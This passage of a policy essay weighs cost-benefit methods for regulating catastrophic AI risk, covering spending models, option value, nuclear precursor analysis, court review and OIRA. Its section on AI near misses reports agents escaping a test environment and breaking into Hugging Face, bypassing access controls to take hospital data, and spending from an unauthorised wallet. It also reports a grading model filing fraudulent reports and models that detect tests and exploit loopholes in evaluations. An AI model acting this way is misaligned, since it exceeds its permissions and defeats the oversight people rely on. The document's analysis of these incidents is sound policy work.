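The economist Charles Jones starts from the same valuation of life in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

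In the baseline of his March 2025 model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
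| Risk of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of extinction is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

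These figures fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The units appear to be mismatched. The model treats the decade as a single period but measures the value of life in years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the spending. With this corrected, even the first dollar of spending in the baseline would bring only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

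That result depends on a pessimistic assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, $1 billion a year for ten years would remove only about 0.01% of the risk, whereas the worked example assumes that verification removes 10%. Jones's starting point is still sound, and it favours cheap, effective measures. At $10 million per life, a programme costing $10 billion over a decade is worth its cost if it lowers each American's risk of death over that decade by 3 in a million.

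### What delay would cost

The verification rule's estimated cost of $1 billion a year leaves out any benefits of AI that the rule delays. Even a short delay could cost more than that. About three million Americans die each year. If each year of progress in AI research would reduce that number by 1%, an 11-day delay would mean about 900 more deaths a year, worth $9 billion. That would cancel the rule's net benefit under the middle expert's estimate, even if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. If AI adds one percentage point a year to economic growth, a 12-day delay would cost roughly another $9 billion a year.

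The agency would have to find out whether verification causes any delay. The delay might be zero if developers can have a model verified while they finish other work on it, but it could be months if models have to wait for a few qualified verifiers. A catastrophe would probably also delay or end AI's benefits, so the agency should add those lost benefits to L if it counts delay as a cost.

Estimates of the gains vary about as widely as estimates of the danger. In a 2021 forecast, Tom Davidson gave a tentative 30% chance that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100. In an earlier paper, Jones examined how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for 10% growth. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered mortality.

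Longer lives matter so much in that result because extra money is worth less to people who are already rich. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, no increase in consumption, however large, outweighs an equal chance of losing half of current consumption. Extra years of life are easier to weigh against lost lives because both are measured in the same units. A later extension of the paper, *The AI Dilemma*, weakens the case for accepting high risks by allowing a pause for safety work and assuming that the economy could also grow without advanced AI. These changes make the comparison more relevant to an agency, because it is deciding whether to delay AI, not whether to give it up forever.

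### Rivals and new dangers

A US rule can also change what developers in other countries do. Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and countries racing to build advanced AI may cut corners, and that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. If verification slows American developers, a less careful foreign rival could take the lead.

Suppose American and foreign developers each account for half of the risk, and verification removes a fifth of the American half, which gives the 10% reduction in the worked example. If the rule also raised the foreign half by a tenth, the total reduction would be only 5% and the breakeven probability would double. If it raised the foreign half by a fifth, the rule would have no benefit. An agreement between countries could prevent that increase and would also spread the cost. Shulman and Thornley calculate that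 a $1 trillion programme which lowered the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

Regulation could also prolong other dangers. Weitzman asked how the extreme risks of climate change compare with those of its possible remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. An AI agency has to ask whether verification would delay tools that protect people, such as a system for detecting new pathogens. Under the middle expert's estimate, verification lowers the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If the delay left the chance of an equally deadly pandemic higher by the same amount, the rule would save no lives on balance. Some economists cited by Jones suggest that faster growth could be safer because it would get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner, but that depends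 on a richer society spending more on safety.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If the agency counted a trillion future people, even the most sceptical expert would value the verification rule at $10 trillion a year. The agency would then have to approve almost any measure against extinction, because nobody can prove that a danger is less likely than one in a billion. Critics of expected value conclude that it needs some limit, or the most extreme scenario will always determine the decision.

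One remedy is a plausibility floor, a probability below which the agency ignores a danger. Weitzman objects that this sets a probability to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. Analysts could also get around the floor by dividing a catastrophe into narrower scenarios. With a floor of 1 in a million a year, an agency would count a catastrophe with a 1 in 100,000 chance, but if an analyst divided it into twenty scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, the agency would ignore them all. Farber's test of credible science would be harder to manipulate, because the result depends on the evidence for a scenario and not on how narrowly someone has defined it.

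Another remedy is to cap what society will pay. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of GDP, so they would have to pay less for each. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test on its own. A cap would stop a single ruinous programme but not a long series of cheap ones. The verification rule costs $3 per person a year, and a thousand similar rules would cost $3,000. To choose among them, the government would have to compare how much risk each removes per dollar.

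Sunstein's argument about "miracles" suggests giving tiny chances of enormous gains the same weight as tiny chances of enormous losses. Under the most sceptical expert's estimate, verification has a 1 in a million chance each year of preventing a catastrophe. Someone could reply that it has the same chance of blocking a discovery that would save as many lives, so the two would cancel out. They would rarely cancel exactly, so the decision would depend on the difference between two numbers that nobody can estimate. An agency in that position should say that the calculation can't settle the matter and base its decision on dangers and benefits for which it has better evidence.

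## Waiting, learning and rules that can be undone

An agency that lacks good evidence today may have more next year, so it could delay its decision, an option OMB's circular advises it to consider. Sunstein sees the appeal but points out that the agency should compare the costs and benefits of delay, which is hard to do without the information it is waiting for.

### Keeping an option open

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, mainly for decisions about wild land. Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. The dam brings a net gain of $10 million if the valley has little value in its natural state, and a net loss of $8 million if the valley is the only home of a useful plant. The two cases are equally likely, so building now is worth $1 million on average and passes a benefit-cost test. If the government instead waits for a survey and builds only if the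 plant isn't there, the average value rises to $5 million. The extra $4 million is the option value of leaving the valley alone for now.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, showed that analysts who ignore the chance to learn will undervalue preservation. The value they leave out is option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the government could learn something by waiting. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, so an agency can count it under Circular A-4's default of risk neutrality. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that for an all-or-nothing choice, option value can't exceed the value of the information itself.

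AI rules can cause irreversible losses as well as prevent them. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, but developers also can't recover what they spent on preparing for verification, and patients can't recover the years in which a delayed drug would have helped them. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) lists sunk investments alongside global warming and damaged ecosystems as irreversible changes.

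The loss L already counts the deaths in a catastrophe as permanent, so their finality is not an extra reason to regulate. An agency should give irreversibility extra weight only where events this year would remove a choice next year. For instance, if a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, no later rule can recall the copies.

### What an answer would be worth

Suppose the agency gives its three experts equal weight and can choose only between the verification rule and no rule.

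| Baseline probability (p) | Net benefit of issuing the rule regardless | Net benefit of the best choice if the agency knows p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −$0.999 billion | $0 (no rule) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$0.9 billion | $0 (no rule) |
| 5% | +$4 billion | +$4 billion (rule) |
| Average | +$0.70 billion | +$1.33 billion |

Knowing which expert is right would be worth about $0.63 billion a year, because the agency could drop the rule in the two cases where it wastes money.

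That alone does not justify waiting. Suppose the answer will arrive in exactly a year. An agency that waits gets nothing in the first year and an average of $1.33 billion in each year after that. An agency that issues the rule now, and repeals it if the answer is unfavourable, gets $0.70 billion in the first year and the same $1.33 billion average afterwards.

Sunk costs could provide a reason to wait. Suppose developers also had to spend a lump sum to set up verification. If the agency acts now, developers would waste that money in two cases out of three, so waiting is better if the lump sum exceeds about $1.05 billion. The agency could also issue the reporting rule while it waits, which gains $290 million on average in the first year. That plan is better than immediate verification if the lump sum exceeds about $0.62 billion.

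The difficulty of repealing rules might also justify waiting. Each extra year that the rule stayed in force after an unfavourable answer would cost $0.63 billion on average, so waiting would be better if repeal took more than about 13 months. But issuing a rule is slow too. White House reviews, public comment and the wait before a major rule takes effect can together take ten months, not counting drafting. Each year's delay in issuing a rule that turned out to be needed would cost $1.33 billion on average, about twice as much as a year's delay in repealing a useless one. If both processes are equally slow, the case for acting now is stronger than if both were instant.

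The rule might also hinder learning, since developers under inspection may not behave as they otherwise would. If the answer could come only while there was no rule, waiting would pay for itself within about 13 months of the answer. But it is at least as plausible that the rule would help learning, because verifiers would see things inside companies that nobody else can. In that case, even a rule that fails the benefit-cost test might be worth issuing as an experiment. If the 5% expert deserves only 10% of the weight, the rule loses about $0.45 billion a year, but knowing who is right would be worth $0.40 billion a year. If one year of verification supplied the answer, the knowledge would repay that year's loss in about 14 months.

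Evidence rarely gives a complete answer, but partial answers are valuable too. With equal weights again, a study that was right four times out of five about whether to believe the 5% expert would be worth $0.24 billion a year, almost five times the cost of the reporting rule.

Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens is the slowest way to learn. One quiet year without a rule would lower the 5% expert's weight only from 33.3% to 32.2%. The weight would take 15 quiet years to fall below 19%, the point at which the verification rule stops passing. If that expert is right, the chance of a catastrophe within those 15 years is 54%. The agency therefore needs evidence from more frequent, less harmful events.

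### Rules that produce evidence

To gather such evidence, an agency can write a rule that requires developers to report incidents, as several current AI bills would, or to test their models for dangerous abilities. It can also add a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a fixed date unless officials or legislators renew it, or a trigger, which tightens or relaxes the rule when a specified event occurs.

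The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, already uses triggers. For 2025, it placed five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which brings extra inspection, according to Davies (2026) in *NRC Annual Assessment*. NEI Magazine reported that the other 90 stayed on the basic inspection programme.

AI companies have experimented with a voluntary equivalent, the "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic has also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). A wait this short limits what the country gives up, but it also limits how much evaluators can find out.

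Before the evidence arrives, the agency should ask each expert what they expect to see and use the answers to choose its triggers. If the evidence turned out to be slightly more than twice as likely under the two lower estimates as under the 5% estimate, the 5% expert's weight would fall below 19% and the decision would reverse. But if all three experts expect the same incidents and disagree only about what those incidents mean, no number of incidents will settle the dispute.

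### How the NRC turns a near miss into a probability

In 1978 a review group urged the NRC to analyse potentially serious reactor failures as they occurred. The next year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the official inquiry gave similar advice. The NRC responded with a programme that studies accident precursors, events that would have led to core damage if more things had gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the process:

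1. A contractor screens the failure reports that plants must file, roughly 100 to 200 a year, and discards about 85% of them.
2. For each remaining report, an analyst takes a computer model of that plant, which contains the sequences of failures that lead to core damage and a probability for each failure. The analyst changes the model to match what happened, so that anything that broke counts as broken.
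3. The model then gives the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, after allowing for repairs the crew could have made. This is the conditional core damage probability.
4. Other staff check the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment. In general, an event at or above 1 in a million is a precursor. The NRC reports those at or above 1 in 1,000 to Congress.

In February 1996, for example, a transformer at the Catawba plant in South Carolina shorted out during a storm, and one reactor lost its outside power. Both emergency generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them, which left half of the essential equipment without power for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 1 in 500. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the working generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the crew then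 had a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 500, though a real model adds up many such sequences.

The programme's most serious incident, apart from Three Mile Island itself, was a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the cables that controlled the safety systems. The NRC estimates that the fire had a 40% chance of leading to core damage.

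Adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the number of years observed gives a rough accident rate. Ten near misses in ten years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, would suggest about 1 accident in 1,000 years. Just counting near misses would be misleading because their severity varies so much. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, but two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

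Near misses can also give warning of a particular accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC later rated the event at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months after it happened, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

### AI incidents as near misses

AI now has its own record of near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page of incidents in which its agents had misbehaved, which listed 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether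 this was ethical. In another, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

The full number of incidents is in dispute. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but made only 27 public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

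The verification rule breaks even at a baseline probability of 1%. With 80 such incidents a year, it would pass if each had, on average, a 1 in 8,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people. With 27 a year, the required chance would be 1 in 2,700. Uncertainty about the number of incidents therefore matters much less than uncertainty about the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to calculate.

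AI researchers have not agreed on what would have to happen between the theft of hospital data and 100,000 deaths. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, broadly agree on how a power failure could lead to a melted core, and they have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail. The 5% expert might think that an agent willing to override its own ethical doubts has already completed the hardest step towards catastrophe. A sceptic could point out that, according to Hugging Face's investigation, the agents that broke into its systems were only trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

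Even if analysts agreed on the chain, they would have to decide how independently its safeguards fail. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 1,000 if they are independent, but almost one time in ten if whatever defeats the first usually defeats the others. Such joint failures are a concern when AI models supervise other AI models. In the hospital case, an automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour as a problem. In October another of OpenAI's grading models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own.

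An agency would also need a better way to learn about incidents. OpenAI found or disclosed most of the 19 cases months after they happened, and if reports can trigger tighter rules, developers have a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents. The NRC uses inspections as well as reports. Eight of its ten precursors in 2024 involved inspection findings, and in one of those cases the plant had not filed an event report.

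A more modest precursor analysis may already be possible. The agency could choose an endpoint nearer than mass death, such as a developer being unable to shut down an agent for a week, and ask how close each incident came to it. Developers' logs and security tests bear on that question. The experts would still disagree about what happens after that week, but they would share an estimate for the earlier steps.

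### Evidence that comes too late, rules that stay too long

An agency that waits to learn more assumes that warnings will come before the catastrophe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of a scientific review that governments commissioned in 2023. AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data, or entrench measures that don't work if they act early. The length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete at least tripled in the year before the review appeared, and an agency could easily spend a year issuing one rule.

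Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A trigger based on test results might therefore not activate for the most dangerous model. Precursor analysis has a similar limitation, because it covers only accidents that build up through observable failures.

These are good reasons not to rely on warnings alone. But someone who is not at all reassured by a lack of warnings could never accept any evidence for relaxing a rule. Supporters of early regulation should therefore have to say in advance what evidence would reassure them, just as opponents should say what would alarm them.

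Opponents of early regulation worry that temporary rules become permanent. Companies that earn up to $1 billion a year from verification would lobby to keep it, and few officials want to have repealed a safety rule just before a disaster. Congress created the terrorism insurance programme as a temporary measure in 2002, and it was still running in 2024. Its survival shows that a programme may outlast its original expiry date, though it doesn't prove that the programme was a mistake.

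This worry could change the decision in the worked example. Ignoring discounting, waiting for the answer would be better than acting now if a useless verification rule had more than an 11% chance of lasting another ten years. That threshold would rise to 32% if issuing the rule took another year after the answer arrived. A strict sunset clause would reduce this risk, but a needed rule could then lapse while Congress was deadlocked. If the 5% expert were right, the lapse would cost $4 billion a year, about four times as much as keeping a useless rule.

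## What courts and White House reviewers accept

Whether a rule is permanent or expires, it has to pass review by OIRA and then, usually, by a judge, because opponents challenge almost every major rule in court. OIRA and the judge will examine how the agency handled the disagreement among the three experts, but they won't decide which expert is right.

### What makes a rule arbitrary

Judges don't enforce Circular A-4, and Executive Order 12866 doesn't give anyone the right to sue over a bad impact analysis. But if an agency relies on its analysis to justify a rule, a serious flaw in the analysis can make the rule "arbitrary and capricious".

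The Supreme Court gave the phrase "arbitrary and capricious" its modern meaning in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to meet it mostly with belts that people could detach, so regulators said they could no longer be sure that the requirement would save many lives. The Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary, partly because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone. It said an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an implausible explanation. The Court added that an agency can't justify a decision just by reciting "substantial uncertainty". The agency has to explain the evidence and how it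 led to the decision.

Judges apply the same test whether an agency issues a rule or repeals one. The agency defending the verification rule would have to explain why the 5% expert deserves at least 19% of the weight, and a later administration repealing it would have to explain why that expert deserves less. Agencies that give reasons usually win. The law professors Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore put the normal success rate at about 70%, though by one count they cite, the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% of its cases by July 2019.

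### Rounding a risk down to zero

The Court decided *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983) in the same month as *State Farm*. The NRC had drawn up a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel to use whenever it licensed a reactor. Some of the waste would stay dangerous for thousands of years. For the table, the NRC assumed that none of this waste would escape once sealed in a permanent repository, although no such repository existed.

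The Court unanimously upheld the assumption. The NRC had disclosed the uncertainty and concluded it was too small to affect any licensing decision. Elsewhere in the table, the NRC had overestimated releases by assuming that all the volatile material in the fuel would escape before the repository closed. The justices also said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Phillips-Robins notes that the Court has let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances, and this case suggests what they might be.

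Two later appeals court decisions seem to disagree. In *Public Citizen v. FMCSA* (2004), truck safety regulators had raised the limit on driving time from 10 hours to 11. In their cost-benefit analysis, they assumed that long hours at the wheel did not raise the risk of a crash, because they were unsure how large the effect was. The court said that this uncertainty was "no justification for disregarding the effect entirely", but it only warned the regulators about this. It struck down the rule because they had ignored its effect on drivers' health.

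In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the court reviewed fuel economy standards for light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had assigned no value to the reduction in carbon emissions because published estimates of that value varied so widely. The court found this arbitrary because the value, though it might be anywhere in a range, was "certainly not zero", and the agency had put dollar figures on other uncertain effects, such as noise and congestion.

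The decisions can be reconciled. The NRC's zero was one entry in a table that probably overstated the harm overall, and the NRC had explained why a more realistic figure would not change its decisions. The fuel economy regulators left out what the court considered the most important benefit of stricter standards, and counting it could have changed how strict the standards should be.

The AI agency can apply the same distinction. If every credible expert had put the probability at 1 in 100,000, counting the catastrophe as zero would change the verification rule's net benefit from a loss of $999 million to a loss of $1 billion, and a judge would probably not object. With a credible estimate of 5% in the record, counting it as zero turns a gain of $4 billion into a loss of $1 billion. An agency can therefore safely ignore a risk only after showing that counting it would not change the choice.

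No court has announced this as a rule, and it leaves a gap where people dispute whether the harm can happen at all. Everyone in the truck cases agreed that tiredness causes crashes and that carbon emissions do some harm, but they disagreed about how much. A sceptic about AI could say that the catastrophe may not be possible, which would make the dispute more like the one over leaks from the NRC's repository. A judge who saw it that way would probably defer to the agency whichever expert it followed. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeated, in a case about a Utah railway, that judges owe agencies substantial deference on such choices in environmental reviews.

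### Numbers that contradict each other

Courts are less forgiving when an agency changes its assumptions partway through an analysis. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the Securities and Exchange Commission had required companies to include shareholders' board candidates in the voting materials sent to shareholders. The commission assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it estimated the benefits, but rarely when it estimated the costs. The court faulted this inconsistency, as well as the commission's failure to quantify some costs or explain why it couldn't, and threw out the rule. The AI agency would make the same mistake if it estimated r by assuming that verifiers would find many serious faults, but estimated C by assuming that they would hardly ever delay a model.

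Two years after *Business Roundtable*, the same court rejected some lawyers' reading of that case as a demand for numbers. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), it upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule that required more investment funds to register and report data, partly to help prevent another financial crisis. The commission had put no figure on that benefit, and the judges held that the law doesn't require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein thinks that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a breakeven analysis, though he would advise the agency to do one. The AI agency's reporting rule is cheaper and also gathers data, so it should be easier to defend than verification.

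*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) concerns the cost of regulation. Congress had told EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA found that it was without considering the cost, which it later estimated at $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court held that no reasonable agency could ignore cost at that stage, but it did not require a formal analysis with a dollar value for every effect. An agency can therefore regulate against a catastrophe whose probability it can't state, as long as it has considered the rule's costs.

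The majority defined cost broadly enough to include a regulation's harm to health. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (2026), by Farber, argues that harm from deregulation should count for the same reason. On that reading, an agency repealing the verification rule would have to consider the catastrophes the rule might have prevented.

### What the statute allows

Before judges consider any of this, they have to decide whether Congress gave the agency the power it is using. Under *Chevron* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

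*Loper Bright* did not change how judges review an agency's facts and predictions. Judges would still defer to the AI agency on whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 5%, but not on whether, say, an old product safety statute covers AI models. A rule against AI catastrophe that rests on a vague, decades-old statute is therefore more vulnerable in court than it would have been before 2024, even if its impact analysis is good. Congress can still give an agency discretion by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable".

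Statutes can also set the level of proof. In a 1980 case on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the Supreme Court required workplace regulators to show a "significant" risk before lowering the exposure limit. Four justices suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while 1 in 1,000 might well be significant. If the AI catastrophe killed 100,000 of 330 million Americans at random, one person's chance of dying in it over 45 years would be about 1 in 1,500 using the highest expert estimate, 1 in 73,000 using the middle one and 1 in 7 million using the lowest. The agency would therefore face much the same dispute if it had to show that the risk was significant.

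A statute can also reduce the evidence of harm an agency needs. The law on cleaning up toxic sites covers substances that "may present substantial danger", and EPA used it to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. According to OConnell (2026), business groups argue that EPA read this wording as permission to act on "mere possibilities of harm". Fox Rothschild's *Parties Trade Post-Argument Letters Over EPA's PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation* (2026) describes their other objection, that EPA relied on an impact analysis and cost figures it should have published for comment with the proposal. This objection matters for AI because developers hold much of the best evidence and want to keep it private.

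### How much OIRA changes

OIRA's economists check whether an analysis follows Circular A-4, whether it compares real alternatives, and whether the rule fits the president's policies. They rarely reject a rule outright. Dudley reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1%. The rate depends on who is in charge. President George W. Bush's first OIRA administrator sent back 14 rules in 2001, but returns fell to four the next year.

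Low rejection rates could mean that OIRA has little influence, or that agencies fix their drafts before it can object. Other evidence favours the first explanation, at least for the influence of analysis. Cecot and Hahn studied 167 of the largest rules in 2020 and found that agencies had quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 22% of them. Without numbers for both, OIRA can't learn much from an analysis about whether a rule is too strict. Hahn and Tetlock concluded in 2008 that analysis rarely, if ever, determines a decision, though it sometimes changes important details.

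A 2024 investigation drew on this research and concluded that cost-benefit analysis was unlikely to stop US rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. This was because OIRA seldom blocks a rule that the White House wants, most analyses are too thin to count against the rules they describe, and courts mainly ask agencies to give reasons. The evidence is slight, since many of the investigation's judgments rest on conversations with two to four people, and some on only one. It also predates the present administration and identified a change of administration as one of its main uncertainties.

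If politics usually overrides analysis, a good analysis won't save a rule that the president opposes. The investigation examined only whether analysis could stop a rule that officials wanted. An agency under an administration hostile to AI regulation could show that verification passes under every expert's estimate and still never get permission to propose it.

### Catastrophes on nobody's agenda

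Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that OIRA's reactive role is a larger problem than its methods. OIRA waits for an agency to propose a rule and then asks whether the benefits justify the costs. This works tolerably well for car safety or air quality, where established agencies routinely look for hazards. But if no agency is working on a potential catastrophe, no agency proposes a rule and nobody analyses the risk. In the worked example, the three experts' estimates would never have reached an impact analysis if no agency had thought of the verification rule.

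Courts don't fill this gap, because they can strike down a bad rule but generally can't hold an agency's priorities arbitrary on the ground that it could have done something more useful. A petition can force an agency to respond, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, citing scientific uncertainty among other reasons. The Supreme Court held that if the uncertainty was too deep for a reasoned judgment, the agency had to say so. That duty existed only because the Clean Air Act already required a judgment about air pollutants, and no federal agency has a comparable duty to judge whether AI might kill 100,000 people.

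Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a regular government-wide review of catastrophic risks, with a group of agencies and at least one round of public comment. The review could recommend rules, research funding or new laws. He cites as precedents the "prompt letters" OIRA sent under Bush, which urged agencies to act on problems they had neglected, and its requirement under Obama that every agency search its old rules for ones worth revising. Livermore argues that agencies are sometimes overactive and sometimes passive, depending on their political surroundings. This is his reply to people who would object that agencies already regulate too eagerly, so OIRA should only restrain them.

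Livermore also says that many measures against catastrophe would pass a cost-benefit test under current methods. That is hard to know before anyone has done the analysis, and for AI it depends on the same disputed probability. The review would at least make officials write down why they chose not to act. He admits that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more staff.

### Counting benefits as zero since 2025

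OIRA has moved further from that role under Executive Order 14192, which makes agencies offset each new rule's costs by repealing old ones. Center for Progressive Reform's *Trump versus Cost-Benefit Analysis* notes that the order puts OMB's director in charge of this regulatory budget without mentioning OIRA's administrator, and that President Trump had not nominated anyone for the administrator's job in his second term. Rutgers professor Stuart Shapiro, quoted in Yahoo News' *The Peak of Trump’s Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation* (2025), says the October 2025 memo that shortened OIRA's reviews of repeals in effect tells OIRA "to turn a blind eye" when a repeal would be costly.

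OMB defends the preference for repeals partly by claiming that deregulation sets off a "virtuous cycle" of benefits through the economy. In *The Case Against Rollback Exceptionalism*, Farber (2025) replies that, by the same logic, tariffs and immigration limits would have to set off a vicious cycle. He urges courts not to favour repeals over other rules.

EPA refused to put a dollar value on health benefits in its January 2026 turbine rule, as part of a wider change covering fine particles and ozone. It argued that the single figures it used to publish had made the public think the agency understood the effects better than it did. In *The Opposite of Smart Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese accepts that single figures can mislead but says the normal remedy is to publish a range. He argues that by publishing nothing, EPA in effect counts the benefit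 as zero, which is also a single figure.

Ranges were in fact common. EPA's 2024 analysis of its gas turbine rule put the benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* cites a 2017 OMB report on 26 of EPA's air rules, which gave total benefits of $181 billion to $665 billion and costs of $42 billion to $50 billion. This is the bounded uncertainty that Sunstein describes, since even the lowest benefit estimate is more than three times the highest cost estimate. EPA could fairly object that these ranges leave out some sources of uncertainty, but it has not shown that those are large enough to bring the benefits below the costs.

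The omission seems hard to reconcile with *Center for Biological Diversity*, but no court has ruled on it yet. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld EPA's 2024 limits on soot and refused the administration's request to cancel them, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. That decision offers little guidance here because the Clean Air Act forbids EPA from considering costs when it sets those limits.

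### The endangerment repeal

A larger test concerns greenhouse gases. In 2009, EPA found that they endanger public health, which obliged it to regulate vehicle emissions. On February 12, 2026, it repealed that finding and all the vehicle standards that depended on it. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes EPA's reasons as mainly legal. EPA argued, citing *Loper Bright*, that the Clean Air Act doesn't let it set vehicle standards to address global climate change. EPA also called the standards futile and said their "enormous costs" were not justified, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026).

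EPA advertised savings of $1.3 trillion from the repeal. Michael Gerrard, writing in the New York Law Journal (2026), says officials never mentioned its $1.44 trillion in costs, which exceed those savings. Fact-checkers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found, in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, that the figure leaves out every benefit of the standards. Two groups of economists have redone the calculation, and both found a net loss. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* says that EPA assumed no climate or air quality costs and counted only about a quarter of the fuel that drivers would have saved. After correcting those assumptions, it finds that the repeal costs Americans more than $800 billion over 25 years. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) puts the net loss at $670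 billion.

In November 2026, Farber called EPA's savings "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026) and argued in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are repealing, which leads to bad decisions. The repeal has critics beyond supporters of regulation. In the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine (2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler judged EPA's legal case unconvincing on its own terms.

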